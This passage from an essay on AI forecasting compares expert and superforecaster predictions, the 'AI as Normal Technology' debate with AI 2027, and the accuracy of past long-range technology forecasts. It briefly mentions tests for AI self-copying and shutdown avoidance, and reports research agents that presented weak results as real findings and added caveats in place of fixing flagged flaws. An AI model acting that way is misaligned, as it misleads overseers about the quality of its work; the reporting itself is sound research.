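| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

On average, the experts had given these outcomes a 24.6% probability and the superforecasters 9.7%. The same improvement in language models produced all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones. The timing made forecasting harder, because participants stopped revising their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, credits ChatGPT with causing many people to expect AGI sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters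 looking only a year ahead did better, with a median forecast that was mostly accurate for benchmarks of AI research.

Across all 38 questions, the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters, partly because they did worse on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. Superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and climate experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and climate experts 0.60 million. In both cases, as in AI, the experts expected more change in their own field than the superforecasters did, which led to smaller errors on AI but larger ones on climate technology.

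Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as individual participants. Many of the questions were about rare events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not beat trend extrapolation.

### Why this says little about 2100

The institute had hoped that near-term accuracy would help identify whose long-term forecasts to trust. It found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the various risks by 2100.

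Waiting for the risk questions to resolve will do little to show which group is right. The superforecasters gave a 99.9999% probability that AI would not cause extinction by 2030, and the AI experts gave 99.98%, so that outcome would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.0002. No AI-caused extinction by 2100 would favour them by a factor of 0.9962 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03. A reader who initially thought the two groups equally likely to be right would then give the superforecasters a 50.7% chance of being right.

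The surprises about AI are much stronger evidence, since the experts had considered them two to four times as likely as the superforecasters had. But they are evidence about the speed of progress, which accounts for only part of the disagreement over risk. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. Under the same assumption, the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' estimate.

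A superforecaster who has seen AI progress exceed these predictions therefore has good reason to expect AGI sooner and some reason to raise their estimate of the probability of extinction, but no reason to adopt the experts' estimate. The question about Bostrom will be a sharper test in 2030, because the AI experts gave it nine times the probability that the superforecasters did.

### Looking for questions that would settle it

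In April and May 2023, the institute tried a smaller, more intensive format called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

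Both groups forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this change came from the debate. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and that three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which counts against Astral Codex Ten's explanation that participants in the earlier tournament had lacked the time to understand them.

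The participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, roughly 5%.

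The figure is so small partly because a person's present forecast is already an average of what they would believe after a "yes" and after a "no", weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Suppose a concerned participant would move to 30% after a "yes" and 20% after a "no", and a sceptic would move to 2% and 0%. If both think the answers equally likely, their present forecasts are 25% and 1%, a gap of 24 points. The gap would be 28 points after a "yes" and 20 after a "no", which again averages 24. The expected gap can shrink only if the two also disagree about how likely a "yes" is. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters had often agreed about near-term AI developments, so few questions could shrink the expected gap.

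The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. Concerned participants would learn most from progress in AI safety research, while sceptics would learn most from new lethal technologies or real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many advances in AI's abilities, which feature heavily in public debate, would not change either group's views much. Both groups thought they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds.

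### A disagreement about precedent

The two groups in the collaboration also agreed more than the headline figures suggest. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%. Sceptics gave a 30% chance, and concerned participants 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low human well-being. The groups differed mainly about how soon such things might happen. The concerned group's median forecast for the year by which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

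The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments that depend on several steps of theory. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, but it also argued that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others extinct, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Both groups therefore took an outside view but used different reference classes, much as Hanson and his opponents had done. Participants on both sides accepted that base rates are harder to use for unprecedented events.

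A reader on the EA Forum thought the results were strong evidence against the concerned group. The reader argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one had failed to persuade people selected for predicting well. The objection is weakened because the sceptics earned their record on a different kind of question, where "not much will change" is usually the right answer. The habit of expecting little change also led superforecasters to give AI a 2.3% chance of the gold medal it won in 2025. The objection still has some force against the concerned group's figure of 20%, which depends on much more than the speed of progress.

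### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey in which it regularly asks AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters about the progress and effects of AI. Participants spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. A survey makes it easier to see how opinions change, but participants put far less work into their answers than they did in the tournament or the collaboration.

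The wording of one LEAP question also caused problems. Panellists had to choose among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, and a critic on the EA Forum objected that they could not answer "none of these". The question also involved predicting how other people would later judge the matter, which differs from giving the probability of each scenario. After readers pointed out that the institute had misreported the answers, it corrected its report and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, and titotal published an explanation of the error.

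The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

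Both dates assume that a majority of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. Each group gave that an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. They gave a 75% chance by 2065 with the assumption, or about 60% without it, so their overall median falls in the late 2050s.

In 2022 the superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the AI experts did, but by 2026 the panel's superforecasters expected it slightly earlier than the panel's experts. The two surveys used different definitions and asked different people, so comparing them doesn't show how large the change was. The panel allows a cleaner comparison because it was asked in both 2025 and 2026 to rate how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among panellists who answered both times, the superforecasters'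 average started lower but rose by 0.39 of a level, nearly catching up with the experts' average, which rose by 0.20.

The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon are easier to check. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam gives a somewhat higher figure of about four hours.

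The same experts expected a horizon of eight hours in 2030, while superforecasters expected it in 2028. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months, which is METR's long-run rate. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes only one and a quarter more doublings, so the experts' 2030 date implies that each doubling would then take well over two years. If horizons keep doubling every seven months from the May result, they will reach eight hours early in 2027.

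## AI as Normal Technology, a forecast from the history of inventions

Most of the forecasts so far give a date for building a certain kind of AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, focus more on how long AI will take to change society. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to be profound but to take decades, because people and organisations adapt slowly. The essay happened to come out two weeks after AI 2027, and readers soon treated the two as opposites.

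### Four stages with different speeds

In this account, a new AI method has little effect until developers turn it into products, people start using them and organisations change how they work. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage. The table adds the limits on speed that the essay describes.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
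| Inventing methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and computing is expensive |
| Building products | An AI code editor | Developers have to learn from real use, where mistakes can be costly |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People need time to change their habits and learn the risks |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Firms, laws and social norms have to change |

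Faster progress in the first stage doesn't remove the limits on the other three, so Narayanan and Kapoor think their forecast would hold however quickly methods improve. They call the forecast their median outcome and give no probabilities. In November 2025, they put dates on some of their expectations in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with the AI 2027 team published in Asterisk. The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply.

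| Prediction | Period | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| AI transforms the economy gradually | Decades | The history of electricity, computers and the internet |
| High-stakes uses lag far behind the newest methods | No end date | The record of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour |
| Strong AGI has probably not arrived, and people still do most work | Until early 2029 | Both sides' judgment of AI's limits |
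| People outperform the best AI in many jobs | At least 50 years | A claim about AI, that high test scores don't make real work easy to automate |
| AI does not meaningfully beat trained teams at forecasting elections | No date | A claim that such teams are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict |

Both groups also expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, that forecast already looks wrong, because AI systems solved famous open problems in 2026.

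The second prediction draws on cases such as a tool that the medical software company Epic made to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors having spotted the sepsis first. Mistakes like this are hard to find in complicated models, and most organisations that make predictions about crime, insurance or child abuse still use simple statistical methods that are decades old.

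### Electricity's forty years and AI's first four

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. The economic historian Paul David found that electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly forty years afterwards. Factory owners who switched to electric power gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. They also had to give workers more freedom and change how they hired and trained them, and they learned how to do all this by experiment.

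If generative AI follows the same schedule from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, its full effect on productivity will arrive in about 2062. At the end of 2026 it is only four years in, so the comparison predicts no economic transformation yet. But AI 2027 predicted much the same for these years. Both sides agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until it approaches strong AGI. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, people from each side looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

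AI has gained users faster than earlier technologies did. In August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults used generative AI, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer was expensive and that most people used AI only occasionally. The survey behind the 40% figure also found that AI assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours, raising labour productivity by an estimated 0.125% to 0.875%. This implies that people produced about a quarter more per hour when they used AI. At that rate, even using AI for half of all working hours would raise productivity by only about 12.5%, and a larger gain would require better AI or reorganised work.

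In September 2025 the two authors reported further figures in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day, which the authors called depressing. They also reported that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Many users had never learned to pick the better model, and this change meant they no longer had to. Some of the delay in adoption is evidently due to product design, which developers can fix quickly.

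Most consumer use of ChatGPT is also outside work. OpenAI put the work-related share at about 30% in 2025, in a report that a reader quoted in reply to AI as Normal Technology. A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts considered AI companies' revenue better evidence, and thought its extraordinary growth suggested that many businesses were adopting AI quickly. But a firm can buy a lot of AI without changing how it is organised. Revenue growth therefore suggests that the third stage is going quickly, but it is weak evidence about the fourth, which accounted for most of electricity's forty-year delay.

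The historical argument also depends on a small reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor name electricity, computers and the internet, all of which people had to operate. Elsewhere in the essay, they reject numerical estimates of catastrophic risk from AI because no useful reference class exists. They can defend using a reference class for economic spread but not for catastrophe, since technologies have spread through economies many times and no AI has caused such a catastrophe. But they have to assume that advanced AI will resemble those earlier technologies, and they acknowledge doing so in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary.

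### From test scores to paid work

The essay's main claim about AI itself is that test scores exaggerate its usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at recalling. Preparing a legal filing takes judgment and is hard to score because it has no single correct answer. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in most professions, tasks that are easier to measure are less like the work that matters.

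Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A forecast like that can come true without showing whether AI can replace a physicist.

The essay recommended testing AI in realistic professional work instead. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) came much closer to this by giving AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects on which judges find the AI's work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

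This result is the strongest evidence against this part of the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor never said how long the gap between AI's performance on tests and in paid work would last, so the result doesn't contradict a dated prediction. Still, someone reading the essay in April 2025 would hardly have expected AI to do two in five freelance projects to a professional standard by the end of 2026.

Freelance projects are easier to hand over than most jobs, though, because the client has already described what they want and the freelancer needs little inside knowledge of the client's organisation. Even the best model's results were not good enough 59% of the time, and a client would have to find out which ones. The index doesn't measure how many clients have switched to AI. Claude Fable 5.2 was among the models that fell short of an employee's standard in Epoch AI's test the same month.

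AI research is the most important case for fast forecasts. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents with what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two unpublished research papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

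The records show that in both runs the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their credit unspent. They tested hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. They had AI reviewers check their drafts, and the reviewers caught many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways.

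Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. The models tested were older than those of November 2026, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer ones. Still, the results fit the essay's distinction, since by mid-2026 agents could do the parts of research that are easy to check but did badly at deciding what was worth finding out.

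### An AI that can do the whole job

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, replied to the essay in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious organisations, although the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training to adopt a sepsis tool, but a doctor can get a second opinion from ChatGPT by typing in the case. In one study, 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

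Narayanan and Kapoor answered that such figures mix serious uses with trivial ones. An American Medical Association survey also found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys' results differ too much to show how common the serious use was. In either case the doctor still makes the decision, so neither survey shows hospitals handing over high-stakes work to AI.

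The AI Futures Project's deeper objection was that people can easily fit AI into their work because it is so general and in some ways so like a person. A lawyer already knows how to consult a paralegal, and can consult an AI in the same way. An AI that could take instructions, learn a firm's habits and move to another task when its first one disappeared would require far less reorganisation than the electric motor, which could do none of these things.

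Electric motors could be fitted into old factories, but they brought little benefit until owners redesigned the buildings. A firm that puts AI workers into an office designed for people may likewise miss most of the possible gain. But it would save on wages from the first day, which gives it a stronger reason to adopt AI than factory owners had to adopt electric motors.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the objection. In the essay, they expect people to move from tasks that AI takes over to tasks it can't yet do. In the joint statement in Asterisk, they agreed that strong AGI would be better than people at making that move, and that the world would not be normal if someone developed and deployed it within a decade. But they doubt that anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so they expect AI to learn it only through use, one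 industry at a time. Their forecast therefore depends on this claim about AI, and if the claim is false, the history of electricity is not enough to support the forecast.

The best example of slow learning in "AI as Normal Technology" is the self-driving car. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, needed only hours, but cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them learn by crashing. The AI Futures Project pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, the obstacle is the amount of data present AI needs, which may fall, rather than a fixed limit set by the world. That is a good reply about learning, but proving that a driver almost never kills anyone still takes a great many miles, however quickly the driver learned.

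### Research that need not wait for customers

AI 2027's authors also argued that their scenario doesn't need wide adoption, because it depends mainly on the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and can use a new model as soon as it works. If AI speeds up their research enough to produce superintelligence, they could use the superintelligence to overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

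The essay said that AI's part in AI research would probably increase gradually, without a single moment when AI began to improve itself. The AI Futures Project agreed that there would be no such moment, but replied that continuous growth can still be extremely fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor explained in September 2025 why they had written so little about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. They thought that AI researchers were nowhere close to it, and that it would not lead to superintelligence anyway, because some of the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, where a better technical design can't remove them. In a footnote on AI as Normal Technology, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if someone achieved recursive self-improvement.

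METR later found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. This supports the AI Futures Project on the first step, since it suggests that at least one company had reorganised its research around AI within a few years. It isn't evidence for or against the later steps, in which faster research produces superintelligence, which then overcomes the obstacles outside the company.

Even if the slow schedule is right, AI could eventually change the world in ways that no earlier technology did. The essay doesn't rule this out, because Narayanan and Kapoor decline to predict what follows the world they describe. When the AI 2027 team asked them about 2035 or 2045, they replied that such scenarios make sense only within the other side's view of AI. That is honest, but it leaves planners with no forecast for the years in which the two views differ most.

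### The position in November 2026

In November 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani founded a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, and restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They sort opinions by whether they take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow it down. They say that many heads of AI companies see only the power, while people who defend existing institutions see only the obstacles. They count themselves among the few who see both.

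Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. One side expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and the other replies that clinical trials take years however fast AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but ask whether computer simulation or different regulation could make testing faster. If reforms like these succeed, the history of slow adoption becomes a worse guide, so their programme is partly an attempt to make adoption faster than the 2025 forecast predicts.

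| Question | 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How fast will capabilities grow? | The argument holds at any speed | They expect rapid improvement to continue |
| Does AI that automates AI research matter? | Not central, and nowhere close | The first item on their research agenda |
| What sets the pace of social change? | People and organisations | The same |
| How should society manage the risks? | Mainly through resilience | The same, with serious reform of institutions |

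The largest change is in the second row. They still don't assume that automated research leads to superintelligence, and they cite the two rejected papers as evidence that agents can't yet automate research. But they now want early warning in case they are wrong. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. The *Remote Labor Index* doesn't fit this pattern well, because freelance work is fairly open-ended and scores on the index rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months. None of the four theses in the restatement includes a date, so the position is harder to test than the essay's forecast of "decades".

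### Observations that would count against it

Narayanan and Kapoor have said their forecast would be refuted if strong AGI were developed and deployed within a decade of their joint statement, or by about 2035. By then it would be too late to plan for strong AGI. High benchmark scores before then won't count against the forecast, because they expect AI to match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They also told readers not to take the disappointing release of GPT-5 as support, since their forecast never depended on capabilities stalling.

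The share of working hours assisted by AI would give earlier warning. Suppose it was 3.5% in August 2024, the top of the survey's range. If the share doubles every year, it passes half in mid-2028. If it rises by one percentage point a year, it reaches half in about 2071. The two paths are far apart by August 2026, at 14% and 5.5%. A high share would be a warning only if productivity rose with it, because people can use AI often and gain little.

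Other results would weaken particular parts of the argument. If hospitals or courts let new AI systems make decisions unsupervised within a year or two of release, the prediction about high-stakes uses would be wrong. If the original authors repeatedly accepted an agent's paper in shadow evaluations, the argument would lose its best evidence that research still needs human judgment. And if people who lost work to AI found that it could also do the jobs they tried to move into, the comparison with electricity would fail where Narayanan and Kapoor rely on it most.

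## How large the errors of past long-range forecasts were

Many doubts about AI forecasts are based on the claim that long-range forecasting is hard. To allow for this, a forecaster needs to know how often past forecasts failed, or by how many years they missed. In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked for such figures for forecasts made at least ten years ahead. His main finding was that it is difficult to learn much from these forecasts.

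### Forecasts that nobody can score

Many old forecasts are too vague to mark right or wrong. In 1964, forecasters expected reliable weather forecasts to come into use between 1972 and 1988, but they didn't define "reliable".

Precise forecasts can also be hard to interpret. In 1980, forecasters expected the world to have 6.35 billion people in 2000, and it had about 6.1 billion. The error was small, but population may be easy to predict. Judging the forecasters' skill requires a baseline, such as an extension of the existing trend, and Muehlhauser usually found none.

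Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. Getting half of their predictions right is a good result for someone who was 50% sure of each, but a terrible one for someone who was 90% sure. Many forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because nobody had a definite plan to check the results.

Open Philanthropy also paid for a new study of old long-range forecasts, knowing it would share several of these problems. The study treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen around a certain year, which led to some strange verdicts. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study. He also checked the common claim that the psychologist Philip Tetlock's early research showed experts' accuracy declining towards chance within five years. Accuracy did decline, but by less than Muehlhauser had assumed when he first heard the claim.

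### One hundred inventions by the year 2000

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found that fewer than half had arrived in time. Eight experts rated each forecast, giving high marks to the widespread use of computers in business and satellite television, and very low marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

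Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, puts the success rate of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts at about 45%. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates, which is an ambiguous statement of their confidence. But they also made a second list of "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted odds of up to 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were more than 83% likely.

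The Brier score measures how much such overconfidence worsens a forecast. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. If Kahn and Wiener gave each innovation a 92.5% chance and 45% of them arrived, their score was 0.45 × 0.075² + 0.55 × 0.925², or about 0.47. A forecaster who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

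About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter test based on dates. A forecast succeeded only if the actual wait for the event was within 30% of the predicted wait. Under this rule, a 2020 forecast that AGI would arrive in 2050 would succeed only if AGI arrived between 2041 and 2059.

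In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) scored forecasts only on whether a technology existed by the predicted date. Ten US Army scientists judged 81 forecasts from the 1990s about warfare in 2020. A technology counted if anyone in any developed country had tested a complete system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally, and the judges could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also describe a small study of mental health care, in which forecasters in 1981 had predicted whether each of 18 developments would occur by 2011.

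| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's innovations | 33 | Experts agreed on average that it had happened | 45% |
| Dated technology forecasts | Up to 10 | It happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% |
| Dated technology forecasts | More than 10 | It happened close to the predicted date | 14% |
| Military technology | 20 to 30 | It existed somewhere by 2020 | 76% |
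| Mental health care | 30 | It occurred, or failed to occur, as predicted | 72% |

The results range from 14% to 76% largely because the studies used different rules for counting a forecast as a success. If an invention arrived 15 years earlier than forecast, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure. Guessing at random would match the mental health result about one time in 20. The 14% is also little evidence about forecasts as long as Cotra's, because Fye and colleagues removed forecasts reaching more than 20 years ahead as outliers.

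They also found that forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, though they couldn't tell why from the data. Forecasters were as likely to predict an event too early as too late, which supports Cotra's view that general doubts about forecasting don't show whether a predicted date should be earlier or later.

Experts' forecasts came true most often, but quantitative methods predicted timing better. A forecaster might therefore trust experts more on whether AGI will arrive than on the year it will arrive.

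### Twenty-five years of world politics

Scoring is fairer when forecasters give probabilities. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasters estimated how likely countries were to openly become nuclear powers and, in 1997, how likely borders were to change. The researchers chose these topics because they change slowly, giving forecasters a reasonable chance of predicting them. The table gives Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts.

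| Method | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Giving every case the base rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Predicting no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The base rates in the table were 12% for nuclear weapons and 23% for borders. Nobody could have known these figures in advance, so beating them is an achievement. Specialists' forecasts about nuclear weapons had half the error of the base rate. On average, they gave a 72% chance to countries that became nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't.

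The sample is small, with 15 nuclear specialists and only three countries that changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they asked easy questions in a calm period.

Many forecasters also raised their probabilities too little for longer periods. A steady risk of 10% every five years means a 41% risk over 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵). Most people who gave at least 10% for five years gave lower probabilities for the longer periods than this calculation implies. Someone who bases a long-range AGI forecast on a near-term probability could make the same mistake.

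### An error bar from the prices of technologies

Price forecasts avoid most of these problems because they can be checked without judging whether an event happened. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 53 technologies, from transistors to milk. For each past year, they extended the trend of the previous five years and compared the result with the actual cost. This produced 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead.

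The model uses the natural logarithm of the cost, which follows a straight line when the cost falls by a steady percentage. Each year, the logarithm changes by a constant amount, the slope, plus a random shock. K is the typical size of the shocks. For transistors, K is 0.24, which means that a year's cost typically lands up to 27% above the trend or 21% below it.

A forecast t years ahead can go wrong in two ways. The shocks of the coming years add up, which contributes K²t to the variance, the average squared error. The forecaster also has to estimate the slope by averaging the last m yearly changes, and that average has a variance of K²/m. An error in the slope repeats every year, so after t years it has grown t times as large and contributes t² × K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the two variances add:

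error variance = K²(t + t²/m)

When a forecast covers more years than the data it is based on, error in the estimated slope contributes more to the forecast's error than future shocks do. Suppose a forecaster uses seven years of data, as in the study behind Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, to forecast 30 years ahead. The variance is K²(30 + 900/7), or about 159K², so the typical error is 12.6K. If the forecaster knew the slope exactly, the typical error would be √30 × K, or 5.5K.

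The real errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks not being independent, since a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Correcting for this raises the typical error in the example from 12.6K to 16.7K, or from 5.5K to 7.5K if the slope is known.

The next table applies the corrected figure of 16.7K to four of their technologies. The last column converts the error into time by dividing it by the yearly rate of progress.

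| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | K | Typical error in cost after 30 years | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | Factor of 56 | 8 |
| Hard disks | 44% | 0.32 | Factor of 210 | 9 |
| Memory chips | 36% | 0.38 | Factor of 580 | 14 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | Factor of 12 | 25 |

Transistors become about three million times cheaper over 30 years at this rate, so an error by a factor of 56 means they would reach the predicted price only about eight years early or late. Solar panels have the smallest error in cost but the largest in time, at 25 years. More data reduces that error to about 15 years when the forecast uses the 33 years of solar prices that Farmer and Lafond had.

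Their data also allow a rough check on algorithmic progress. Across the 53 technologies, K is on average about three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, plus 0.02. If efficiency improves 1.7 times a year, K would be about 0.43, and a five-year forecast from seven years of data would typically be wrong by a factor of five. If the true rate was 3 times a year, the forecast was wrong by a factor of about 16. Under the model, a miss this large should occur about one time in 12. An error bar based on other technologies would therefore have shown that the single rate was unreliable before anyone knew the right one.

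Checking one trend forecast against another helps less than it seems to. Wright's law, a common alternative to extrapolating a technology's cost over time, relates the cost to the total amount produced. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts from the two methods usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. Two AI forecasts that extend different trends could likewise agree and both be wrong.

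Recent forecasts of how technologies spread also have wide ranges. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) fitted S-shaped curves and tested the method's accuracy. Its median forecast is that solar panels will supply about 85 trillion kilowatt-hours a year in 2050, with a 90% chance that the figure will be between 18 and 290 trillion. The top of that range is about 16 times the bottom, even though there are decades of good data on solar power.

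### When the slope changes

The formula assumes that the true slope never changes. Michael Clements and David Hendry, who study economic forecasting, found that shifts in the average level or growth rate of a quantity cause more systematic failures than other errors in a model. A model that leaves out a relevant factor can still be right on average if conditions stay the same. After a shift, its forecasts will be consistently too high or consistently too low until someone corrects them.

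Even a small change in slope can cause a large error over a long period. Suppose the slope changes by K, the size of one ordinary yearly shock, just after a forecaster makes a 30-year forecast. The change alone produces an error of 30K, nearly twice the typical error of 16.7K in the example.

Progress can also jump. AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden advances and found ten clear cases in which one event brought more progress than the previous rate would have brought in a century. One was the atomic bomb, measured by explosive power per kilogram. Because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps, their list can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary trend has one.

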